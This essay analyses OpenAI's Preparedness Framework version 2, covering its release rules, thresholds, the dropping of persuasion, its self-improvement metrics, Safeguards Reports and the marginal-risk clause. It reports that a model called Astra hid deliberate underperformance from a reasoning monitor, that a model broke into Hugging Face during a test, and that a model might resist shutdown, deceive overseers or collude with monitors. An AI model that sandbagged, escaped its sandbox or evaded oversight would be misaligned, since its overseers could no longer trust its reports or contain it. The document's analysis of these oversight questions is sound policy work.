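This edit mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI explained Astra's Critical rating by saying that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That ability would not have met the "all software projects" part of the 2023 definition. Astra might still have qualified under the other part, which covers new kinds of attack and which OpenAI didn't change.

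### Releasing a High model

The largest practical change is to the release rule. Under the Beta, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High after mitigation. Under version 2, it may release a High model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm.

Under the Beta, the release of Model M, which was High for biology, depended on a second round of biology tests. Under version 2, M stays High, and OpenAI asks how someone could use it to cause mass harm, what would stop them, and how well each protection works. If the Safety Advisory Group is satisfied, it can recommend release.

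There is a good case that the new rule is clearer, since under the old one a model could score lower by refusing to answer, even though it still had the knowledge. OpenAI added in its change log that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. Stein-Perlman called the old approach to misuse "deeply confused" and thought the new framework fixed it and had a more sensible structure.

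Version 2 arguably requires OpenAI to show less. Because the Beta defined Medium risk, it set a target for a model with its safeguards in place. In biology, such a model could help experts but not people with basic training. Version 2 has no such target. Stein-Perlman objected that its phrase "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right standard for any dangerous capability, and that OpenAI didn't say how confident it had to be that the safeguards worked. He thought this meant the framework wasn't much of a commitment.

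Mowshowitz called the new rule both "a rather large retreat" and "not a functional change". These descriptions can both be true because the Beta already allowed release once OpenAI had reduced the risk, but didn't specify how. Readers could therefore hope that OpenAI would remove the dangerous ability itself. In version 2, OpenAI said explicitly that it would rely on safeguards, and Mowshowitz doubted that they would hold for long against determined users, especially if the model was well above the High threshold.

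The change probably makes little difference when safeguards are good, but it matters more when they are doubtful, because outsiders can no longer compare the protected model with a written description of acceptable risk. However, a model could easily pass the old comparison for the wrong reason.

### Which deployments count

OpenAI applies version 2 to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. It gives four examples:

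- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights
- a minor update or a smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

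The second example goes further than the Beta, which defined deployment as release for external impact. OpenAI can also bring a model under the policy partway through training if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. But it dropped the Beta's fixed rule of retesting whenever effective computing power more than doubled. If a model is below High, versions that OpenAI derives from it, for instance by fine-tuning or compressing it, ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

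The rule's weakness is that OpenAI has to judge what a model might plausibly do before testing it. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. OpenAI's practice now appears to be broader than this rule. In November 2026, OpenAI described separate stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### How OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold

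Before deployment, OpenAI runs the scalable evaluations on every covered model. Each evaluation has a warning score set in advance, called an indicative threshold. Staff put the results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

The group can then decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a deep dive, which may include an assessment by an outside organisation. The group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a score above the indicative threshold doesn't determine the decision by itself.

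Interpreting test scores requires some judgement. A strict pass mark would have given the wrong result for deep research's hacking scores, which were inflated by looked-up answers, and perhaps for o3-mini's 0% on one coding test. But the same discretion would let OpenAI explain away a worrying score. OpenAI also chooses the tests, sets the indicative thresholds and decides when a deep dive is necessary, and version 2 includes none of the actual pass marks.

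OpenAI relied on automated tests partly for speed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update followed reports of much shorter safety reviews. It quoted Johannes Heidecke, whom it identified as the company's head of preparedness, as saying that automation had helped strike "a good balance". Under version 2, OpenAI sends its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports to the Safety Advisory Group and promises the public only information about the results and safeguards. The article incorrectly stated that OpenAI would publish the reports with each launch.

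Mowshowitz thought it very unwise to rely on automated tests alone near a threshold, and wanted OpenAI to be generous with deep dives. Stein-Perlman proposed a safety buffer to allow for what a model could do with better elicitation. If the indicative threshold on a test were 50% and a model scored 45%, OpenAI would treat the model as having crossed the threshold under a ten-point buffer. Without the buffer, the group might conclude that it hadn't, even though OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability.

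Cyber scores have since risen so quickly that narrowly missing a threshold is not very reassuring. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was now planning as though each new model could reach High. This goes further than version 2, in which OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

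OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra, based on internal test results and expert assessments, was a similar precaution at the higher level. Version 2 has no intermediate rating for a model that might be Critical, and OpenAI ran more evaluations before making the formal designation.

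## Why was persuasion dropped and AI self-improvement added?

In April 2025 OpenAI set out for the first time the conditions a danger must meet before the framework's main rules apply to it. It then dropped persuasion, demoted nuclear and radiological threats, and split up the old model autonomy category. One part of that category, AI self-improvement, became a Tracked Category.

### The five criteria

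Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in severe harm as the framework defines it.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost, or in the hands of that kind of person.
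- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Biological weapons easily meet the criteria. A model could coach a novice through making a known pathogen, and OpenAI can test models on laboratory troubleshooting. An outbreak could kill thousands, a novice couldn't have had this help from a model in 2021, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

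The harm from nuclear weapons is severe enough to track, but OpenAI has trouble measuring how much a model would help someone build one. The knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI also said that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, make it less plausible that a chatbot's help would lead to a bomb. Mowshowitz, who objected to most of the other removals, accepted dropping the nuclear category as reasonable prioritisation.

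OpenAI split model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It judged self-improvement to be a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable" risk because AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track. It decided that its threat models for the other two were not mature enough.

The distinction between tracked and untracked capabilities is not sharp. OpenAI says some untracked capabilities cause no direct harm but weaken the safeguards against other dangers. Self-improvement could be described in much the same way, since faster research harms nobody until it produces a model that can do harm in some other way. Mowshowitz thought autonomy was emerging too quickly to leave untracked, and cited RepliBench, a new benchmark that he took to show models were close to being able to replicate themselves. He also objected to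 OpenAI's general approach of defending only against threats it can describe in detail. Version 2 removed the place that the Beta had kept for "unknown unknowns".

### The Research Categories

OpenAI created a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. It promised to develop threat models and tests for them and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI attached a "potential response" to each category:

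| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety or capability tests than in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability |
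| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, and gather resources, causing severe harm through illegal acts | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with monitoring models or sabotage safety code | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, show that the safeguards hold up against this behaviour |
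| Nuclear and Radiological | Meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or gain access to a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

What OpenAI must do about a dangerous capability depends on whether the framework tracks it. Under the Beta, a model able to survive and replicate in the wild was Critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. Under version 2, the listed response to a model that could copy itself and resist shutdown is to move replication into the Tracked Categories, after which OpenAI would still have to write the thresholds.

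### The case for and against dropping persuasion

OpenAI did not put persuasion on either list, saying that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion fails. The only technical ground Mowshowitz could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

On that reading, OpenAI's position is easy to understand, because a propaganda campaign takes time and journalists, courts and rival campaigners can respond to it. The effects of GPT-4o's political audio almost vanished after a week. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

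According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI would no longer assess models for persuasion risk before releasing them. It now relies on three other tools. Its usage policies forbid customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its Model Spec prohibits using them to manipulate political views, and its investigators look for misuse such as covert influence operations. The investigators can catch a campaign only once someone has started it, and the usage policies and Model Spec don't measure how persuasive a new model is.

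OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists "human agency", which includes helping users make their own decisions, among the Model Spec's five core values. OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the new text.

Several experts told Goldman and Kahn that dropping persuasion was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and other think tanks, said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against manipulated media, noted that language models are becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were downgrading risks just as their systems were getting close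 to posing them. One safety researcher, who spoke anonymously, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the problem, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapon.

Radsch's examples are serious, but most harm to individual children would fall short of thousands of deaths, so they are a better argument for having some policy on persuasion than for putting it in this framework. OpenAI's own 2023 definitions make a stronger case for including it. High meant being as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical meant being able to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A model like that could plausibly help start a civil war or a run on the banks, either of which would be severe harm. Mowshowitz also questioned whether the harm could be remedied, since people who have been persuaded may not want to undo it.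 He added that a model this persuasive could probably convince people that it wasn't persuasive.

If no such model existed and nobody knew how to measure one, OpenAI would have had a good reason not to track persuasion. But the Research Categories are meant for that situation, and OpenAI didn't explain why persuasion wasn't one of them. They do include parts of what OpenAI counted as persuasion in 2023. Deception is now in Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering is in Long-range Autonomy. No category covers mass political influence anymore.

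### Persuasion since 2025

The evidence that AI can persuade people has become much stronger. The June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al.) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This goes beyond the Beta's description of Medium, which was about matching typical human writing, but it doesn't establish High. Getting someone to give to charity is much easier than changing the course of a country, which would also depend on reach and on how long the effects last. Still, under the Beta, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a new model was Medium or High before releasing it. It hasn't had to make that decision since April 2025.

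OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026, when it listed "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk in its legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets out no tiers of capability for manipulation, though it sets out three for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control. It again prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The return of the category therefore changed little about how OpenAI decides whether to release a model.

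The same document has somewhat more on the dangers OpenAI had moved to the Research Categories. Its tiers for loss of control cover a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive. A Tier 2 model, for example, does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of detection. OpenAI says these tiers are exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement.

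### The self-improvement thresholds

A model counts as High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI chose this as an early milestone, by which it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it would need at Critical.

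A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, at five times the speed of equivalent progress in 2024, sustained for several months.

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took 4 × 5 = 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI doesn't say which dates it counted from. About seven months, or 30 weeks, passed between the release of o1-preview in September 2024 and that of o3 in April 2025, and a fifth of that is six weeks. The same pace of research could therefore be Critical under one calculation but not the other.

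The indicator is slow to respond because the pace must last for several months. A company producing a generation every four weeks would produce three in three months. Mowshowitz made the same calculation, then guessed the true number would be at least four, because each new model would speed up work on the next. He called the lagging indicator "way too late" and thought thresholds this high make sense only if OpenAI acts once it expects to reach them.

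An online essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, estimates that the delay would allow about three years' worth of progress. At exactly five times the 2024 speed, three months would yield 15 months of progress and six months would yield 30, so three years' worth would take a little over seven months. Progress made while research was still accelerating would add to the total. The essay also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement or "several months", and it contrasts the fivefold speed-up with a twofold one that Anthropic used. It proposes instead stopping development when a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two months. METR measures models this way, and under the proposal an independent body would do the evaluation.

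Critics disagree more about the High threshold. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model can help researchers as much as an assistant would without being able to do an assistant's job, and thought a percentage speed-up would have been a clearer test. He guessed that giving each researcher one strong assistant might speed up their work by 50% to 100%. He also asked why the baseline was 2024 when OpenAI uses 2021 for biology. He thought that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to High in April 2025. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, didn't think the threshold was too high, because he didn't find models below it frightening in this category.

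Reaching High in self-improvement has fewer consequences than in the other two categories. It requires High-standard security controls, but version 2 lists no safeguards against misuse or misalignment specific to self-improvement. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI would be willing to sell access to a model at that level through its API.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but below High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases this on five tests, which the company had introduced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

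| Test | Task | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days | 78.05%, or 32 of 41; better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the warning score for High |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | Strong performance |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one graphics processor | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
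| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open-source model in five hours | Scores plotted without comment |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Scores plotted without comment |

OpenAI had dropped Monorepo-Bench, an older test in which a model has to make requested changes to code, because models were nearing the maximum score. It dropped another test, OPQA, after finding that some of the problems couldn't be solved under test conditions. These changes were reasonable, but they make it hard to follow progress towards High from one system card to the next.

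The NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the model saves:

score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model in about 28% of the original time. OpenAI cautioned that success on such a small model doesn't show that Astra could design and run the training of a frontier one. PostTrainBench Lite has a different limit. Its score measures how much of the gap between a raw model and a finished reference version the tested model closes, and it stops at 1. A model that did far better than the reference would get the same score as one that only matched it, so the test is of little use for detecting superhuman research ability.

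More importantly, all five tests measure what the model can do alone on a set task, whereas High is defined by how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers. That depends on how many researchers use it, how well their tools work and how much computing power they have. The tests can suggest that a model is near the threshold, but they can't show how much faster the research is going.

Outsiders have also played little part in evaluating AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, it was the only Tracked Category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that SecureBio tested biology and Irregular tested cybersecurity, but it reports no outside testing of self-improvement.

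The results also measure Astra's ability only if it was trying. To study sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it, then checked whether a monitor reading the model's written reasoning would detect this. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Monorepo-Bench, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, these experiments show that it could hide its ability but not that it did so in the self-improvement tests.

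### The automated research intern

Three days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The two announcements don't necessarily conflict. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

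Other figures in the post make it less clear that OpenAI is below High. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. If an hour of agents' work were as valuable as an hour of a good mid-career engineer's, the average researcher would have had about three such assistants. If it were worth only a third as much, the average would still be about one, which is roughly the level that defines High.

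But the threshold refers to every researcher, and usage varied widely. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. An hour of agent time may also be worth much less than a third of an engineer's hour, since agents can spend many hours on work that nobody uses. OpenAI found that agentic tools were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but warned that faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research is then limited by the remaining human tasks and the supply of computing power. In the body of the post, OpenAI didn't compare any of these figures with the High threshold.

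OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That is close to the leading indicator for Critical, although OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision and might not be superhuman. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on its website that he had "a strong expectation" that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He called for extreme caution. OpenAI has acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and has promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't adequately safeguard.

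## When does OpenAI judge safeguards good enough, and can a competitor's release change that?

When a model reaches High capability, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. There is no fixed pass mark, and the group recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards meet this standard. A competitor's release can affect that decision because the group considers the danger that other companies' models already pose. A separate clause also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

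### The Safeguards Report

Staff present the evidence in a Safeguards Report. They begin by listing the plausible ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one they choose safeguards, a method of measuring how well each safeguard works, and an efficacy threshold, which is the result it has to achieve. In version 2, OpenAI says the report should include:

- the routes to severe harm, each matched with safeguards and security controls
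- details of how well the safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place
- any notable limitations of the information

Model M, the invented model from the earlier examples, can help a novice make a known pathogen. Training M to refuse might stop a novice who asks for instructions directly, but it won't stop someone who steals the weights, so staff would also need security controls. Matching each route to a safeguard is more useful than the Beta's second round of capability tests, because it makes an unblocked route easy to see. But it misses routes that staff haven't thought of, and OpenAI only asks them to address "all plausible known vectors".

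OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need few new ones and little new stress-testing. However, safeguards that worked for one model may not work for a more capable successor.

The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose changes, such as giving the model to fewer people. It tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If OpenAI later finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working, it promises to check the evidence and review whether its protections are sufficient, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the model in the meantime.

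### What OpenAI can claim

An appendix to version 2 lists the claims that a Safeguards Report might rest on, with examples of evidence for each.

| Threat | Claim | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | **Robustness:** users can't get dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | How much effort expert testers need to break through |
| Malicious user | **Usage monitoring:** OpenAI stops misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale | How much misuse the monitors catch, and how fast staff act |
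| Malicious user | **Trust-based access:** the people who have access won't use it to cause severe harm | A gradual release, with monitoring for abuse |
| Misaligned model | **Lack of autonomous capability:** the model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Misaligned model | **Value alignment:** the model applies human values even in new situations | Attempts to provoke harmful or deceptive behaviour |
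| Misaligned model | **Instruction alignment:** the model follows its instructions, and these rule out severe harm | Large-scale tests in realistic settings |
| Misaligned model | **System oversight:** people and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions | Whether monitors catch an agent trained to be hostile |
| Misaligned model | **System architecture:** the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm | Attacks on the sandbox and its permissions |

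Some of these claims are much easier to support than others. The evidence for trust-based access comes only from widening access slowly and watching for trouble, which could be noticed too late if a single trusted customer turned out to be a terrorist. Lack of autonomous capability is a test result rather than a safeguard, and it will stop being true as models improve. Value alignment is probably the hardest to establish, since a model that recognises a test might behave well only while being tested.

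System oversight depends partly on monitors that read the model's reasoning. In OpenAI's sandbagging experiments, such a monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors, and a Safeguards Report that relied on this kind of monitor would have to address that result.

Under version 2, a single claim may be enough if it adequately addresses a route to harm. OpenAI's practice now appears to be stricter. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. In November 2026 it described several layers of protection, intended to limit the damage if one fails. During training it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, because it is less certain of the model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as more people get access.

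### One claim, from safeguard to evidence

If OpenAI wants to rely on usage monitoring to release M, monitors have to notice that a user is working on a weapon, and staff have to act on the alert before the user has learned enough to do harm.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, M has ten million conversations a day, and ten of them are with people trying to make a pathogen. An automated monitor flags nine of the ten, but it also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. Staff receive nine real alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. At 100 alerts per person per day, OpenAI would need about 100 reviewers. If a more careful model screened the alerts first, removing 99% of the false ones and keeping eight of the nine real ones, a couple of reviewers could handle the remaining 108 or so.

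How quickly OpenAI responds also matters. If a novice needs M's help for several weeks, closing the account within a day prevents most of the harm. If one answer supplies the missing step, closing the account a day later is too late, and OpenAI would have to block the answer automatically.

The monitor's average catch rate can also be misleading, because its chances of catching each of a user's conversations aren't independent. A user who needs five conversations and finds a disguise that the monitor doesn't recognise, such as posing as a vaccine researcher, may get through all five times. If the chances were independent, a monitor with a 90% catch rate would miss all five conversations only once in 100,000 cases.

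The appendix suggests ways of testing most of this. Testers can attack each monitoring and review process to measure how much misuse it catches and how many of its alerts are correct. OpenAI can set response times for its reviewers and check whether they meet them. It can also measure how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, and how many new accounts a tester can open before anyone notices, since closing an account does little good if its owner can open another.

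Staff would then estimate in the Safeguards Report how many dangerous users would still get past the safeguards, and note that real attackers may be more inventive than the testers. The Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI gives no figure for the residual risk it would accept. Version 2 doesn't specify a minimum catch rate, a maximum response time or a degree of confidence. It calls for "robust and effective" safeguards and says the group can recommend release when it is "confident" in them. The efficacy thresholds could be more definite, but OpenAI sets them one safeguard at a time and doesn't commit to publishing them. It also describes the appendix as illustrative and not a definitive checklist.

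The appendix is firmer on security. In it, OpenAI says it "will require" measures for High models including layered defences, strict access limits, staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits. It doesn't say how capable a thief these measures must stop.

Staff fix the warning score for capability tests in advance, but Version 2 has no such rule for safeguards, so staff could see a monitor's results before deciding what result it needed. This strengthens Stein-Perlman's objection that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be. OpenAI also commits to having outsiders stress-test its safeguards only if it decides that a release warrants it and high-quality testing is available.

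There are good reasons not to set one fixed limit on the probability of severe harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an event that kills 2,000 people means an average of two deaths a year, while the same chance of a pandemic that kills two million means 2,000. Both events count as severe harm, but few people would accept the same probability for both. The right limit also depends on who has access to the model. A weakness in M's refusals may be tolerable if only 50 vetted laboratories can use M, but not if anyone can.

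Any precise figure for the residual risk would rest largely on guesses, because there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to calculate the probabilities. OpenAI acknowledges in version 2 that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. A fixed standard can also mislead. Under the Beta, a model could meet the standard by refusing test questions.

These are arguments against a universal number, but they don't rule out a standard for each release. OpenAI could announce beforehand, for example, that a skilled tester should be unable to get a full set of instructions out of the model in 200 hours, and then publish the result. The group would still have to use judgement to choose the test, but outsiders could see whether the model had passed.

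OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, but it still judges whether safeguards are sufficient. In November 2026 it wrote that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". It added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The looser wording may simply reflect the wider range of decisions the new process covers, such as whether a model can move on from the research stage.

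### Rivals in the baseline

Safeguards are expensive. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds about 20% computing overhead. A company that takes on this overhead while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage. It may also prevent less harm than it hopes, because a terrorist it turns away can use another company's model.

The usual approach is to consider marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says this approach is often appropriate because it measures how much a model increases risk. The result depends heavily on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, the models of a particular year, or whatever a company's competitors offer now.

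OpenAI's biology rating uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so competitors' releases don't change it, but they can affect how the company responds to the rating. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

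In another invented example, a rival publishes an unprotected model that gives dangerous help to 400 people. With strict safeguards, M would help ten people, eight of whom already use the rival's model, so M adds two. With looser safeguards, M would help 50 people, 40 of whom already use the rival's model, so M adds ten. M would also have added ten with strict safeguards if the rival had released nothing, so the looser safeguards now look as good as the strict ones would have looked then.

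This reasoning is partly right, since people who already have a dangerous tool gain little from a second one. But in this example the total still rises from 402 people to 410, and the estimate that 80% of M's dangerous users already have an alternative would be very hard to check. Some of them might not know about the rival's model or be able to run it. M might also be better than the rival's model at the step where most novices fail.

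Version 2 sets no conditions on this part of the assessment. The group doesn't have to announce that a rival's release influenced its decision, or show that OpenAI's safeguards are stronger than the rival's.

### The marginal-risk clause

OpenAI does attach conditions in section 4.3, the marginal-risk clause. It applies when another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI is "able to rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires, but only if:

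- it assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- it will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment"
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and will "share information to validate this claim"

A rival's release doesn't remove the need for safeguards. At most, OpenAI could require less of them, subject to the three conditions and only in the capability area concerned. For example, a rival's reckless release of a cyber model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. Some reports have misread this as allowing OpenAI to release a Critical model merely because a rival has released one. Version 2 already allows OpenAI to release a Critical model, whether or not a rival has, if there are sufficient safeguards during development and at release.

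OpenAI may have added to the confusion in its April 2025 announcement, where it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a "high-risk system", although the levels in version 2 describe capability, not risk. The announcement did include all the conditions for an adjustment. Fortune (2025) quoted the sentence about adjusting requirements, reported that it had drawn criticism, and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

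The case for the clause is that strict protections may add little safety when anyone can already get the same capability elsewhere, while they still restrict legitimate users. OpenAI's model might refuse to help a biologist, for example, while a terrorist could use the rival's model. The clause also gives OpenAI a reason to expose a rival's poor practices, since it has to announce any adjustment publicly.

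The first objection to this provision is that its minimum standard depends on the rival's safeguards. OpenAI says that it wants to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety" by staying more protective than the other developer. But if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard meets that condition. The assessment of overall risk is then nearly the only limit on how far OpenAI can lower its own safeguards.

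That assessment could let risk build up. In the earlier example, M's looser safeguards raised the number of people getting dangerous help by about 2%, which OpenAI might reasonably call too small to be meaningful. If five companies made the same judgement in turn, the total would rise by about 10%. This is plausible because GovAI lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that also consider their competitors' models when assessing marginal risk.

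One early reviewer of version 2 accepted the clause's basic logic but thought a company could easily use it as an excuse, especially when the rival's model was well behind its own. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to name the rival, to rely on the clause only if its own model was no more capable than the rival's, and to have a trusted third party confirm that its protections included everything the rival had and more. Version 2 doesn't require any of this.

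### Who checks the conditions

OpenAI itself would confirm that a rival had crossed a threshold without comparable safeguards. It could check a model with published weights by downloading, retraining and testing it. Checking a model that runs only on the rival's servers would be much harder. OpenAI could try to jailbreak it, but couldn't see the monitoring behind it or how quickly the rival's staff closed suspicious accounts. OpenAI would know even less about a system that a rival had developed but not released, which the clause also covers.

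OpenAI would also assess the overall risk, without having to consult anyone else, and would decide the same way it decides on releases.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing if OpenAI adjusted its safeguard requirements without acknowledging it, because OpenAI doesn't publish the required level as a figure they could track. Lowering the standard also looks much the same from outside as deciding that the existing standard is easier to meet now that a rival has raised the baseline, and OpenAI would have to announce only the first.

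Version 2 doesn't specify who would receive the information supporting a claim that OpenAI's safeguards are still more protective than the rival's. OpenAI might publish the information or show it only to a government agency. A full comparison would also require details of the rival's protections, which the rival has little reason to provide.

A web search in December 2026 found no report that OpenAI had invoked the clause. It probably hasn't, because formal use requires a public announcement. We can learn little from the search about how often a rival's model has influenced an ordinary sufficiency decision. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, it said the rating required stronger safeguards.

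### The proposal for shared thresholds

In late 2026 OpenAI began to argue for dealing with careless rivals differently, by holding every developer to the same standard. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quoted the company's hope for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". Such baselines would help define "sufficient", which OpenAI hasn't done in its own framework.

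On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measurement on which developers could base common limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a body of text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. With a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2, and with a probability of 1, it would be 1.

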